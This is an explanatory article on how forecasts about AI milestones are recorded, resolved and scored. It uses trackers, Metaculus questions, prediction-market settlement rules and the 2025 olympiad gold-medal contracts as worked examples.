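# Tracking Forecasts of AI Milestones and Checking Whether They Came True

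## What does a forecast need before anyone can check it?

A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity, with a date and ideally a probability. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence concern milestones, which are defined capabilities or events that people are watching for, such as a score on a difficult exam or the first program that can do an accountant's job. Companies, researchers and governments plan around such forecasts, so they have a practical reason to find out which ones came true. This is hard because people often talk about AI without a deadline or a measurable threshold, and they may disagree about what a forecast meant once its date arrives.

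A checkable forecast starts with a statement. Someone, often not the speaker, then records it in enough detail for a stranger to judge the outcome from the record. Over the following weeks or decades, forecasters may change their minds, and the thing they are measuring may change too. The final stage is resolution, the formal decision on what the outcome was. Whoever decides applies the resolution criteria, the written conditions for each possible outcome. If those conditions do not permit a fair decision, the question closes without an outcome. Forecasters call this annulment, and websites often display it as "N/A" or "ambiguous".

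The last step is to score the forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalises confident mistakes much more severely. Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events occur. About four in five of the events that someone called 80% likely should have happened. All of these methods need a well-kept record, and a bad one is hard to fix after the event because by then everyone knows which interpretation favours whom.

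### Where people keep AI forecasts

A prediction market is an exchange where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. On Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the best known, a winning contract normally pays one dollar, so a price of 35 cents implies roughly a 35% chance. Each contract's rules name a resolution source, which is the publication, leaderboard or organization used to determine the outcome. Because traders have money at stake, they have a reason to correct wrong prices, but also to fight over the rules. Markets suit questions that settle within months, because few people want to tie up their money for years.

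A forecasting platform collects and combines probability estimates without trading. AI forecasters cite Metaculus most often. Under its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, users propose questions, elected volunteers review them, and only the site's administrators may resolve them. Each question has an open date, a close date after which nobody can update their forecast, and an expected resolution date. The site strongly discourages changes once a question is open, since new wording could alter the meaning of forecasts already submitted. It also rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, which is sensible but favours questions about numbers that somebody already publishes.

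Expert surveys put the same questions to a chosen group at a set time and publish the spread of answers, usually with the median. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such panel, called LEAP. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of dated claims with verdicts on the old ones, reports that LEAP's experts expected AI's share of US electricity use to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030, and AI-assisted work hours from 2% to 18%. People can check figures like these once they agree on whose statistics to use. The median isn't any particular expert's forecast, and it can be wrong even when a tenth of the panel was right, so a record that keeps only the median loses most of what the survey found.

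Scenario documents describe the future as a story with specific dates, as *AI 2027* did in April 2025. A checker has to work out which sentences the writers meant as predictions. Graders sometimes summarize the result as a pace multiplier, which measures how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule.

Trackers are spreadsheets or sites that list forecasts with their wording, dates, status and evidence. The AI Prophecy Index follows 56 predictions by three people (the researchers Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner) beside a chronology of 37 events. It labels its verdicts as AI-assisted and tells readers to check the linked source, and its hit rate counts only predictions judged confirmed or incorrect. Trackers can include forecasts by executives and commentators who would never enter a probability on a forecasting platform.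 But these people didn't word their forecasts to be graded, so the person who keeps the tracker has to supply many of the terms for judging them.

### Goals, warnings, conditional claims and stories

Before filling in a record, the keeper has to decide whether the statement was a forecast or a goal. The AI Prophecy Index notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly committed the company to an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are goals, so the keeper should check whether the company delivered what it described, both by its own definition and by an outsider's. Altman gave no probability, and a company may well set a target that it expects to miss, so a Brier score for a missed goal would grade a belief that nobody expressed. Checking is harder because the company that sets the goal also does the work and usually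 announces the success.

Warnings are harder to check. In 2025 the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause billions in damage or hundreds of deaths seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor marked this as likely false because no strong sign of it had appeared. But the claim was about what systems *could* do, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about that. Tests of dangerous capabilities, or near misses, would be more direct evidence. People may also act on a warning and prevent what it described. And a warning can be worth giving when the event has only a 5% chance of happening, in which case its author also expected it not to happen. Organisations that want a warning to lead to more than a later argument can attach a trigger, which is an observation chosen in advance that should prompt a stated action.

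To check a conditional claim, a checker must first establish whether the condition was met, and then whether the prediction came true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that if the trend of the previous six years continued to the end of the decade, frontier systems would be able to carry out month-long projects on their own. If the trend breaks in 2028, the condition has not been met, so a tracker should record the claim as void, not as a miss. If the trend holds and the systems still cannot do month-long projects, the claim is wrong.

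An illustrative scenario may serve a different purpose. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) quotes Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as hoping to be concrete enough that readers would object and write their own version. For a scenario with that aim, the useful checks are whether events are happening in the order and at the speed it describes, and whether its causes lead to its effects. Scoring each sentence as a separate bet would be unfair to the writers. It could also overstate the scenario's accuracy, since one with two hundred minor details could collect many hits.

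Some entries in trackers describe the present rather than predict the future. For example, the AI Prophecy Index scores the claim that no major AI lab has made a quantitative commitment to redirect computing power or labour to safety work at the critical moment. This claim may be true and important, but it should be listed separately from forecasts.

### The fields of a record

Lunt had pictured himself gloating at Christmas 2027 about how wrong *AI 2027* had been, then realised that it would not count unless he registered his own predictions publicly, so he did. He predicted that the market for AI companions will at least double, which a grader could check given a source for the market's size. He also predicted that AI will not "substantially" speed up software projects, but two honest graders could look at the same data in 2027 and disagree about whether a speedup was substantial.

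The first field is the verbatim wording, because every paraphrase contains an interpretation. Elon Musk's 2024 claim, as Taylor records it, was that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". A paraphrase that drops "probably" turns a hedged guess into a flat assertion. The record also needs the speaker's name and a note on whether they were speaking for a company; without these, nobody can assemble a track record or see who had a stake in being believed. It needs the date the forecast was made, because "next year" and "within six months" have no meaning without it. When the engineer Jack Gallagher bet that "by this time next year" people would mostly have stopped using Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, Taylor had to insert "Oct 30" in brackets to make the sentence checkable. The approval checklist at Metaculus requires absolute dates for this reason.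 The record also needs an archived copy of the forecast, since people edit and delete their posts.

A forecast also needs a probability or a range of dates. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did. His Brier score, which penalizes error, is 0.36, while a forecaster who had said 95% would have scored 0.90. Without the recorded probabilities, the two forecasts would look equally wrong. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, gave 2028 as his median date for an AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish. A median date means an even chance that the event comes later, so he would not be proved wrong if no AI could do this by January 1, 2029.

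Most disputes begin with an unclear threshold. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100 by 2021. Near the end of 2021, the parties needed an arbiter because nobody could say what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, the robotaxi company, will "expand to London". Some people would count a press release, others a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these would come months apart. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock proposed testing a question by asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could answer it definitively. According to Metaculus, "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does badly on this test because even a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a goal.

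Forecasts about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, often omit the success rate from their threshold. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" by mid-2026. The natural measure to check this against is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, as 12 hours at 50% success. By that standard, Schrittwieser's forecast came true months early. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the horizon of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 4 hours at 80% success, half of what Schrittwieser predicted. His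 forecast doesn't specify a success rate, so its wording can't settle which standard applies.

A forecast needs a deadline, because without one, a prediction that hasn't come true can always be called early rather than wrong. In 2024 a commentator who posts as teortaxesTex predicted that a model of modest size would match OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025. Taylor found that DeepSeek's V3.1 fell short and that V3.2 scored about the same as o3 but came out in the fourth quarter, and therefore judged the forecast "false, but close". That verdict is much more informative than "eventually true", which is all Taylor could have concluded if the forecast had no deadline.

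A forecast needs a resolution source to settle the facts. A question may be about what the source itself will do (when will the World Health Organization declare a pandemic over?) or about the underlying truth, and Metaculus assumes the second unless the question's writer stresses otherwise. Because of that default, a question needs a fallback source in case a publication ceases or a leaderboard closes. Metaculus' *QUESTION TEMPLATE* has lines for a primary and a secondary source. A source that is still being updated can also have gaps. As of the last entry in its update log, dated May 8, 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models that had no time horizon.

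People who record forecasts often forget to say what does *not* count as fulfilling them. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among the common failures. Both satisfy the wording of a question but miss its purpose. For example, Aschenbrenner predicted that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The AI Prophecy Index marked this as confirmed by adding up the entire cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which came to more than $270 billion, though it conceded that the companies may not report "pure" AI revenue separately. Much of that money pays for ordinary storage and computing. Aschenbrenner may still have been right, but the total does not show it. If the entry had said "general cloud revenue does not count", the Index would have had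 to look for better evidence.

The grader is the person, panel or program that judges whether a forecast was met. Some records specify little else. For example, two people bet $1,000 on whether the mathematician who posts as @littmath will say, on December 31, 2030, that AI has generated interesting mathematics. The terms of the bet are clear, but as a forecast about AI it depends too much on one man's taste, health and willingness to answer, which is why Metaculus keeps such questions to a minimum. The evidence field records what the grader relied on, so that a reader who disagrees can find the exact step to dispute.

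Finally, a forecast needs a log of its revisions. According to the AI Prophecy Index, Cotra's median in January 2026 for time horizons at the end of that year was 24 hours. In March, after a strong result from Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, but trackers should score both the original and the revision. If a tracker overwrites the first number with the second, nobody can check how good her January forecast was, and someone who revised every week would look remarkably accurate by December.

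### How to prove that a text existed on a given day

The simplest tool is a web archive. The Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, saves a copy of a page on request at an address that contains the date and time. Anyone can then compare the saved copy with the live page. This method requires trust in the archive, works poorly on pages behind a login and on some social networks, and can't show edits made before the first capture. Site owners can also ask for copies to be removed. It is therefore best to save a page on the day of the statement, preferably in two archives.

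Cryptographic timestamps need less trust. They rest on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length string; with the common function SHA-256 the string has 64 characters. The same file always yields the same string, a changed comma yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with a matching string. The steps are these:

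1. The forecaster saves the prediction as a file and computes its hash.
2. She sends only the hash to a timestamping service. A conventional service signs the hash together with the current time. OpenTimestamps, a free alternative, combines the hashes of many users into one and writes that into the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy, so that backdating an entry would mean rewriting the ledger.
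3. Later she publishes the file. Anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the stamped one.

The text can stay secret until step 3, which helps when a forecast is sensitive or might influence the outcome. A short prediction needs random characters at the end, or a reader could hash likely sentences until one matched.

A timestamp proves that the text existed no later than the stamped time, but not who wrote it or whether it was the only one. A forecaster could stamp ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. The defence is to announce each hash publicly, under one's own name, on the day it is stamped, so that observers can count the predictions that have not been revealed.

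### A complete entry, from a loose sentence to a score

Suppose a newspaper columnist named J. Marsh writes on November 23, 2026 that "AI agents will soon do a week's work." Nobody can check this forecast because Marsh doesn't say which agents, how soon, whose week of work, or how reliably. The person tracking the forecast proposes a measurable version and asks Marsh to accept or amend it, because if the tracker set the threshold alone, the forecast would be the tracker's and not Marsh's.

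The proposed time horizon is 40 hours, the length of a working week. The proposed success rate is 80%, because a worker who fails at a job half the time can't be said to "do" it. Naam gives a time horizon of 4 hours for early 2026, so reaching 40 hours requires a tenfold rise, or 3.3 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the rise would take about 13 months, until the spring of 2027. At the slower doubling time of 170 days that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected in 2025, it would take about 19 months, until that autumn. A deadline of December 31, 2027 is therefore a fair reading of "soon", with a little room.

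METR had called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so they could not have reliably settled a forecast with a 40-hour threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new round of November 20, which added tasks that take people far longer. The entry should not rely on the new tasks giving trustworthy readings at 40 hours, and the fallback covers the case where they don't.

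The proposal also makes Marsh's claim much narrower. METR draws its tasks mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, makes them self-contained, and compares the models with people who, like new hires, come to the job without background. Work inside a company is messier. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, AI handles real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee. The entry's title must therefore mention METR's tasks rather than "a week's work".

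Marsh agrees, and puts the chance at 60%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verbatim wording | "AI agents will soon do a week's work." |
| Speaker | J. Marsh, columnist, writing in a personal capacity |
| Date made | November 23, 2026 |
| Archived copy | Captures of the column in two web archives, same day; timestamped hash of this entry, November 25 |
| Checkable version | Will an AI model reach an 80% time horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks by the end of 2027? |
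| Probability | 60% (Marsh, by email, November 25, 2026) |
| Threshold | METR's central estimate of the 80% horizon is 40.0 hours or more |
| Deadline | The developer releases the model by December 31, 2027, and METR publishes the figure by March 31, 2028 |
| Resolution source | METR's time-horizon page, using the task suite that METR treats as current on the day of publication |
| Fallback source | If METR discontinues the measurement, or calls values near 40 hours unreliable: an 80% horizon from an organisation independent of the developer, on tasks that human experts have done against the clock, under the same dates. If no such figure exists, annulment |
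| Does not count | 50% horizons; developers' own figures; extrapolations from other indices; the hours an agent spent running; many short tasks added together |
| Grader | Two people with no money or employment at stake; a third decides if they disagree |
| Evidence | Empty until resolution |
| Log of revisions | November 25, 2026: Marsh accepts the checkable version |

The entry settles two borderline cases now, before anyone knows whom the answers will help. In the first, METR publishes a central estimate of 43 hours with a confidence interval from 15 to 130. The entry resolves as yes. Requiring the whole interval to clear 40 hours would be defensible, but that is a much harder forecast than the one Marsh made. An interval this wide is plausible. Lee notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check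 of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the second case, METR corrects its estimate after the entry has resolved. The resolution stands, even though a note by METR (2026) suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher.

In the other case, the developer releases a model on December 20, 2027, and METR publishes a figure of 41 hours for it in February. The answer is again yes, because the claim concerns what existed by the deadline. The entry allows three months of grace because METR needs at least one or two weeks for an evaluation, and often longer. If METR is still publishing usable figures but skips that model, the entry resolves as no. That may be unfair to Marsh, but otherwise the graders would have to guess.

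In one hypothetical outcome, METR lists a new model at 44 hours in October 2027, with no note that the figure is unreliable. The graders confirm that the figure is an 80% horizon, save a copy of the page, paste the link into the evidence field and mark the forecast as met. Marsh's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If METR's highest figure had been 31 hours when March 31, 2028 passed, the score would have been 0.36. An annulled entry gets no score. If Marsh later writes that the column was really about office work, readers can check that claim against the log's line for November 25, 2026.

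## How do prediction markets and forecasting platforms decide that an AI milestone has been reached?

Marsh's graders had nothing to gain from either answer, but traders on a prediction market win or lose money depending on how a contract is settled. The price before settlement is a forecast of that decision. It is also a forecast about AI only if whoever settles the contract pays out if and only if the milestone has been reached.

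### Reading a price as a probability

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 35 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects 50 cents from each share, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Another trader, who thinks the chance is 20%, values "no" at 80 cents, so he buys it at 65. Trading slows when nobody with spare money thinks the price is wrong by enough to make a trade worthwhile. The price is then roughly the traders' average belief, weighted by how much each of them will risk. In contracts about AI, correcting a wrong price is often not worth the effort.

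A distant deadline is one reason a market price can stay wrong. Suppose a trader is 90% sure of a milestone four years away and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. To her, a "yes" share is worth 90 cents in four years, or about 74 cents today, and a "no" share is worth about 8 cents today. Because the two prices add up to roughly a dollar, she buys "yes" when it costs less than 74 cents and "no" only when "yes" costs more than 92. She doesn't trade at prices in between, even though 75 and 91 cents imply quite different probabilities. Besides lowering what she will pay for "yes", the long wait therefore creates a wide range of prices in which errors can persist, because correcting them would earn her less than investing elsewhere.

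Traders noticed early, in the best-known bet on AI and mathematics, that long-running markets tie up their money. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A reader opened a market on it at Manifold, where people trade in a play currency called mana. Another reader bet the price down from 58% to 40% and called it a steal, but complained that the trade would tie up his money for years. The first reader then listed possible remedies: small interest-free loans, margin loans against long-term bets, a fee on idle cash, and side markets on what the price would be at some nearer date.

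Thin trading does more damage because the price alone doesn't reveal it. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists a contract on whether an AI would win olympiad gold during 2026. By about June of that year, 99 traders had exchanged about $6,000 on it. The price rose from 70 to 81 cents in about a day, in trades of no more than $71 each, and over the following week a single account bought nearly all the new "no" shares. A report that "Polymarket gives it 82%" would have described small bets by a few people. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12% with nine traders.

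Very low prices are also unreliable because traders have little to gain by correcting them. If "yes" costs three cents, a trader who is certain that the event won't happen has to put up 97 cents to earn three, perhaps months later. Many don't, so a price may stay at two or three cents only because nobody cares to correct it.

Some traders also know the answer already. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) describes newly created anonymous accounts that made hundreds of thousands of dollars on well-timed bets about a ceasefire between the United States and Iran. AI contracts are at least as exposed, because a company often knows the relevant facts for days before anyone announces them. For the 2025 olympiad, the timeline in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) shows that OpenAI announced its result at 1 a.m. on Saturday, July 19. Google DeepMind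 reportedly had its own result on Friday afternoon but waited until Monday, because companies working with the organisers had agreed to hold back. Google's staff and the people who graded its answers therefore knew the result all weekend, while traders were still guessing. Insider trading makes prices more accurate, but outsiders lose money to insiders and so have good reason to avoid contracts where they expect insiders to trade.

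AI companies can also decide whether the event happens at all. One trader on Manifold said that a reason to bet against a gold medal was that DeepMind might find it too expensive to run its system on the 2025 problems. If traders were 90% sure that a system could do it, and thought there was a two-in-three chance that its owner would try and then publish the result, the price would be 60%. Anyone who read that price as a forecast of capability would underestimate the traders' confidence in the system by 30 points.

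### Who settles the question

On Manifold, the person who wrote a question normally resolves it, and may hold a position in it. Creators can also resolve a question to a percentage instead of yes or no, or annul it and return the stakes. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* was new to the site and had to ask the traders how to settle one answer while leaving the others open. The creator planned to treat the physics, chemistry and biology olympiads as pen-and-paper exams, but a trader pointed out that 20 of the 50 points in physics come from experiments, so an AI that scored nothing on them could hardly win gold. Letting creators resolve their own questions is quick and cheap, so the site can carry thousands of questions that no exchange would list, but the quality of each question depends on its creator.

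On Metaculus, only administrators resolve questions. Forecasters can dispute their decisions in the comments, and since no one has staked money, the worst result of a bad decision is a distorted track record. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, files its contract terms with the regulator. Its staff determine the outcome from the source named in those terms, and Kalshi has the final say if traders object.

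Polymarket hands the decision to outsiders. It uses a system called UMA, whose participants hold a crypto token of the same name and vote on disputed facts. In 2025 the process ran as follows:

1. When the outcome seems clear, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, commonly $750. Since August 2025, only accounts on an approved list may propose.
2. A two-hour window opens. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final, the contract pays, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
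3. Anyone who disagrees can post an equal bond and dispute the answer. The first dispute only cancels the proposal and calls for a new one, which weeds out careless proposals cheaply.
4. If someone disputes the new proposal too, the question goes to the token holders. They and the traders spend a day or two arguing over the evidence in public.
5. Holders who have staked their tokens then vote for yes, no, an even split, or "too early to say". They submit their votes in hidden form for about a day and reveal them over the next, so that nobody can copy an early leader. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it.
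6. If enough tokens agree, the contract pays out on that answer. The winner of the dispute takes part of the loser's bond, and voters who chose a losing answer or stayed away forfeit a little of their stake to those who chose the winning one. Without enough agreement, the vote goes to another round.

The design assumes that honest voters will converge on the truth because it is the easiest answer for strangers to coordinate on. This works well when the facts are plain, but when a contract's wording has two possible readings, the penalty in step 6 encourages voters to guess how others will vote rather than choose the better reading. Large token holders then have a lot of influence over the result. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* cites a Bloomberg finding that nine wallets control more than half of the tokens used in dispute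 votes. Their owners could together block any answer they disliked, and the steps above don't prevent voters from also holding the contract.

### Four contracts on one gold medal

The olympiad gives high-school students three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs and counted a score only when all three agreed.

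These facts still left room for argument. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao at length. He pointed out that the contest would be much easier if a team leader could give students several days per problem, rewrite the questions for them, submit only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdraw a team that had failed. He declined to comment on any company's self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest. His position is reasonable, but the people who settle prediction market contracts can't decline to judge a result, because they have to pay one side.

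Yudkowsky foresaw a different problem, in the definition he and Christiano used when they first argued about the olympiad in November 2021. They borrowed it from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by a group of researchers for an AI that could win gold, which required the developers to release the AI as open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging a claim true even when the capability existed. Without the open-source condition, he put the chance of the capability existing by the end of 2025 above 16%. Christiano said 8% for an AI built before the contest. Four years later, the open-source condition accounts for much of the difference between the contracts below.

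Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Both understood the question well, but their predictions differed slightly. Christiano meant an AI built before the olympiad, while Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of the year, and a model trained that autumn might have seen the solutions online. One trader repeatedly decided against betting for this reason, adding that the rule favoured "yes" because it needed only one of them to agree. If each man had an independent 10% chance of wrongly acknowledging success, the chance that at least one would do so is 19%. The market's creator said he would first wait for the two to confer, but confirmed that the market would still resolve yes if they continued to disagree.

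Christiano explained before the contest how he would judge the result. He would accept proofs in ordinary language or in a formal system, with no partial credit. The company had to have written the software, built the computing cluster and chosen the settings before July 15, and it couldn't run a hundred systems and report the one that won. If it published times only for the problems it had solved, he would assume that the system had divided its time equally among the open problems until it found a solution. For example, if two problems were left in a four-and-a-half-hour day, each would get two and a quarter hours, so a solution that took three hours would earn no credit. He expected companies to grade themselves and would accept their grades if they looked defensible. He would give an attempt within a week of the contest the benefit of the doubt about tampering, and a later attempt less.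 He wrote that he would not love a claim of victory by Yudkowsky based on a late-2025 attempt, but that it would not be crazy either. In that case, they "just weren't predicting the same event".

His statement didn't cover every case. Earlier in the year, traders on Manifold had argued about whether a new model would count if it scored gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them before. One thought this should settle the bet at least in spirit, while another bought 10,000 mana of "no" during the exchange. Christiano replied that he would judge only on the 2025 olympiad. Until then, two well-informed traders had been betting on different interpretations of the same question.

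After OpenAI's announcement the price rose to 93%, and a commenter under Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved yes with Christiano's confirmation. A person compiling a tracker could easily record the market as annulled, because several stored copies of the Manifold page carry the header "Resolved N/A, Dec 9". But on one of those copies, users are still discussing the market months after that December, with a live price of 82%. The header probably belongs to a second version that Manifold briefly ran for its sweepstakes, in which players could win cash prizes. According to a comment on Manifold, the site had created that version "in haste" and closed it because the criteria weren't good enough. If so, Manifold accepted wording for the play-money market that it considered too loose for cash prizes.

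The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* relied on written rules instead of famous judges. The AI had to work on the 2025 problems under the human time limits, without internet access and without having seen them before. Reliable publications had to report the result by August 20, 2025, a deadline meant to leave time for grading while limiting the chance that solutions would leak into a model's training data. The rules also said that gold on an earlier olympiad would not count, a question that traders in the other market had argued over for days. They didn't require a company to release its model, so the July results satisfied them, and the official grading of Google's entry removed most of the doubt that Tao's objections might have raised.

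Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) covered whether a model that outsiders could already use would reach gold. To count as publicly accessible, a model only had to be available to some people unconnected with its developer. The market's creator resolved it as no on July 29, mainly because no public model came close to gold in an evaluation by MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics contests.

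A trader objected that researchers had just published a paper in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, solved five of the six problems. The creator answered that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution twenty times. He argued that once answers are online, people who know a solution can unintentionally nudge a model towards it. In the extreme case, they could put the solution in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. He promised that if the same prompting method also brought the same models to gold or near it on the 2026 problems, he would admit his error and pay every "yes" bettor twice what they would have won. The trader's objection still has some force, because the question closed nine days after the olympiad did, which left little time to find a fair prompting method, and the rules had not said what help a user could give. To his credit, the creator explained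 his decision publicly and said what evidence would change his mind.

Under the first sentence of the Polymarket contract, as Struct reproduces it, "yes" would pay if "any AI gets a gold medal" by December 31, 2025. A later sentence named two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a separate prize for publicly shared models. "Yes" would pay if either source showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. Newspapers reported two gold medals that year, but OpenAI and Google had kept their models private, so neither could win the challenge or the prize. About $1 million changed hands among 929 traders, and the last trades were at 99.9 cents for "no".

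| Contract | Who or what decided | Did the model have to be public? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky, Manifold | Either man's acknowledgement | No | Yes, as a commenter reported |
| One-month deadline, Manifold | Creator, under detailed rules | No | The July results met the rules |
| Publicly accessible model, Manifold | Creator's judgement | Yes, to some outsiders | No, July 29, 2025 |
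| Two outside prizes, Polymarket | Two prize bodies, with UMA for disputes | Yes, under both prizes' terms | Last trades at 99.9 cents for "no" |

The Polymarket traders who bought "no" had probably read the contract correctly. Its broad first sentence led casual readers to think the question was about AI and mathematics in general, but its narrow list of sources meant that the payout depended on open-source releases. Before the contest, one trader on Manifold remarked that real-money markets stood near 30% while Manifold stood near 70%, and another guessed that the lower prices were for an open-source AI. If that was right, the forty-point gap mostly reflected different contract terms rather than disagreement between the two groups of traders. Someone who bought "yes" on the one-month market and "no" on Polymarket could have been right on both.

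Polymarket then used nearly the same text, with the same two sources, for its 2026 contract, the thinly traded one that Struct showed at 82 cents for "yes". Its few traders may have expected an open model to win one of the prizes. They may equally have read only the first sentence, and with so little money in the contract, other traders had little to gain by correcting such a mistake.

A question can resolve clearly to "yes" and still provide little information about AI progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had anticipated that winning gold would depend on how hard the year's problems were, so he gave a separate 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem and fixed a rule for picking it in advance. The rule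 usually picked problem 6, but it picked problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This mattered in 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof solved an algebraic problem 6 but not the combinatorial problem 3, which counted as the hardest under the rule. In 2025, neither company's model solved problem 6. AI had therefore won gold, which Christiano thought 8% likely, without solving the hardest problem. A tracker that recorded only whether AI had won gold would miss the second result, which is better evidence about the ad hoc problems he had expected machines to find hard.

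### What is the date on "weakly general AI" a date for?

People who want a single number for AI progress often quote a Metaculus question about when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system. The title sounds like a question about the arrival of human-like intelligence. The resolution criteria, from 2020, describe one system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, which means passing for a human in typed conversation;
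- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a reader has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- score at the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

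The system must also be unified rather than a bundle of four specialised programs. It must be able, for example, to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it sees in the game.

In 2020 each item looked like a reasonable marker of breadth. But the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, was last held in 2019, and nobody ever won its silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) attracted only five forecasters, whose median was July 2031, and the site resolved it as "Ambiguous". The medal could no longer be awarded, and "never" would have been an odd answer to a question about AI. The question about weakly general AI is still open because its writer asked for a test "of the type" that would win the prize, and anyone could in principle organise one. With the contest gone, somebody else has to decide how long the conversations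 should last, how expert the interrogators should be, and how many of them the machine must fool.

The other criteria have become outdated in different ways. Language models have scored above the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics for years, but it is harder to show that a model trained on much of the web has seen fewer than ten SAT exams, and no developer has a reason to try. *Montezuma's Revenge* was a famous obstacle for game-playing programs in the 2010s, but large laboratories have since moved on to tests that their customers care about. A current system might well pass all four parts, but the question can resolve only if somebody runs the tests on one system under these conditions and announces the result, and the administrators accept it.

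How a milestone is judged affects how to read the community's forecast date. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved sixteen months later, from April 2027 to August 2028, even though AI systems improved quickly on almost every benchmark in use during that period. Taken at face value, this shift suggests that forecasters saw AI improve and concluded that the milestone was further away than they had thought.

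Much of the movement may come from time passing. If a forecaster thinks the event has the same chance of happening each month until it happens, her median is always the same distance ahead, so each month without a resolution makes the date a month later. The median was 20 months away in August 2025 and 25 months away eleven months later, so the date slipped by sixteen months. On this reading, the passage of time accounts for eleven of those months, and only the other five need an explanation.

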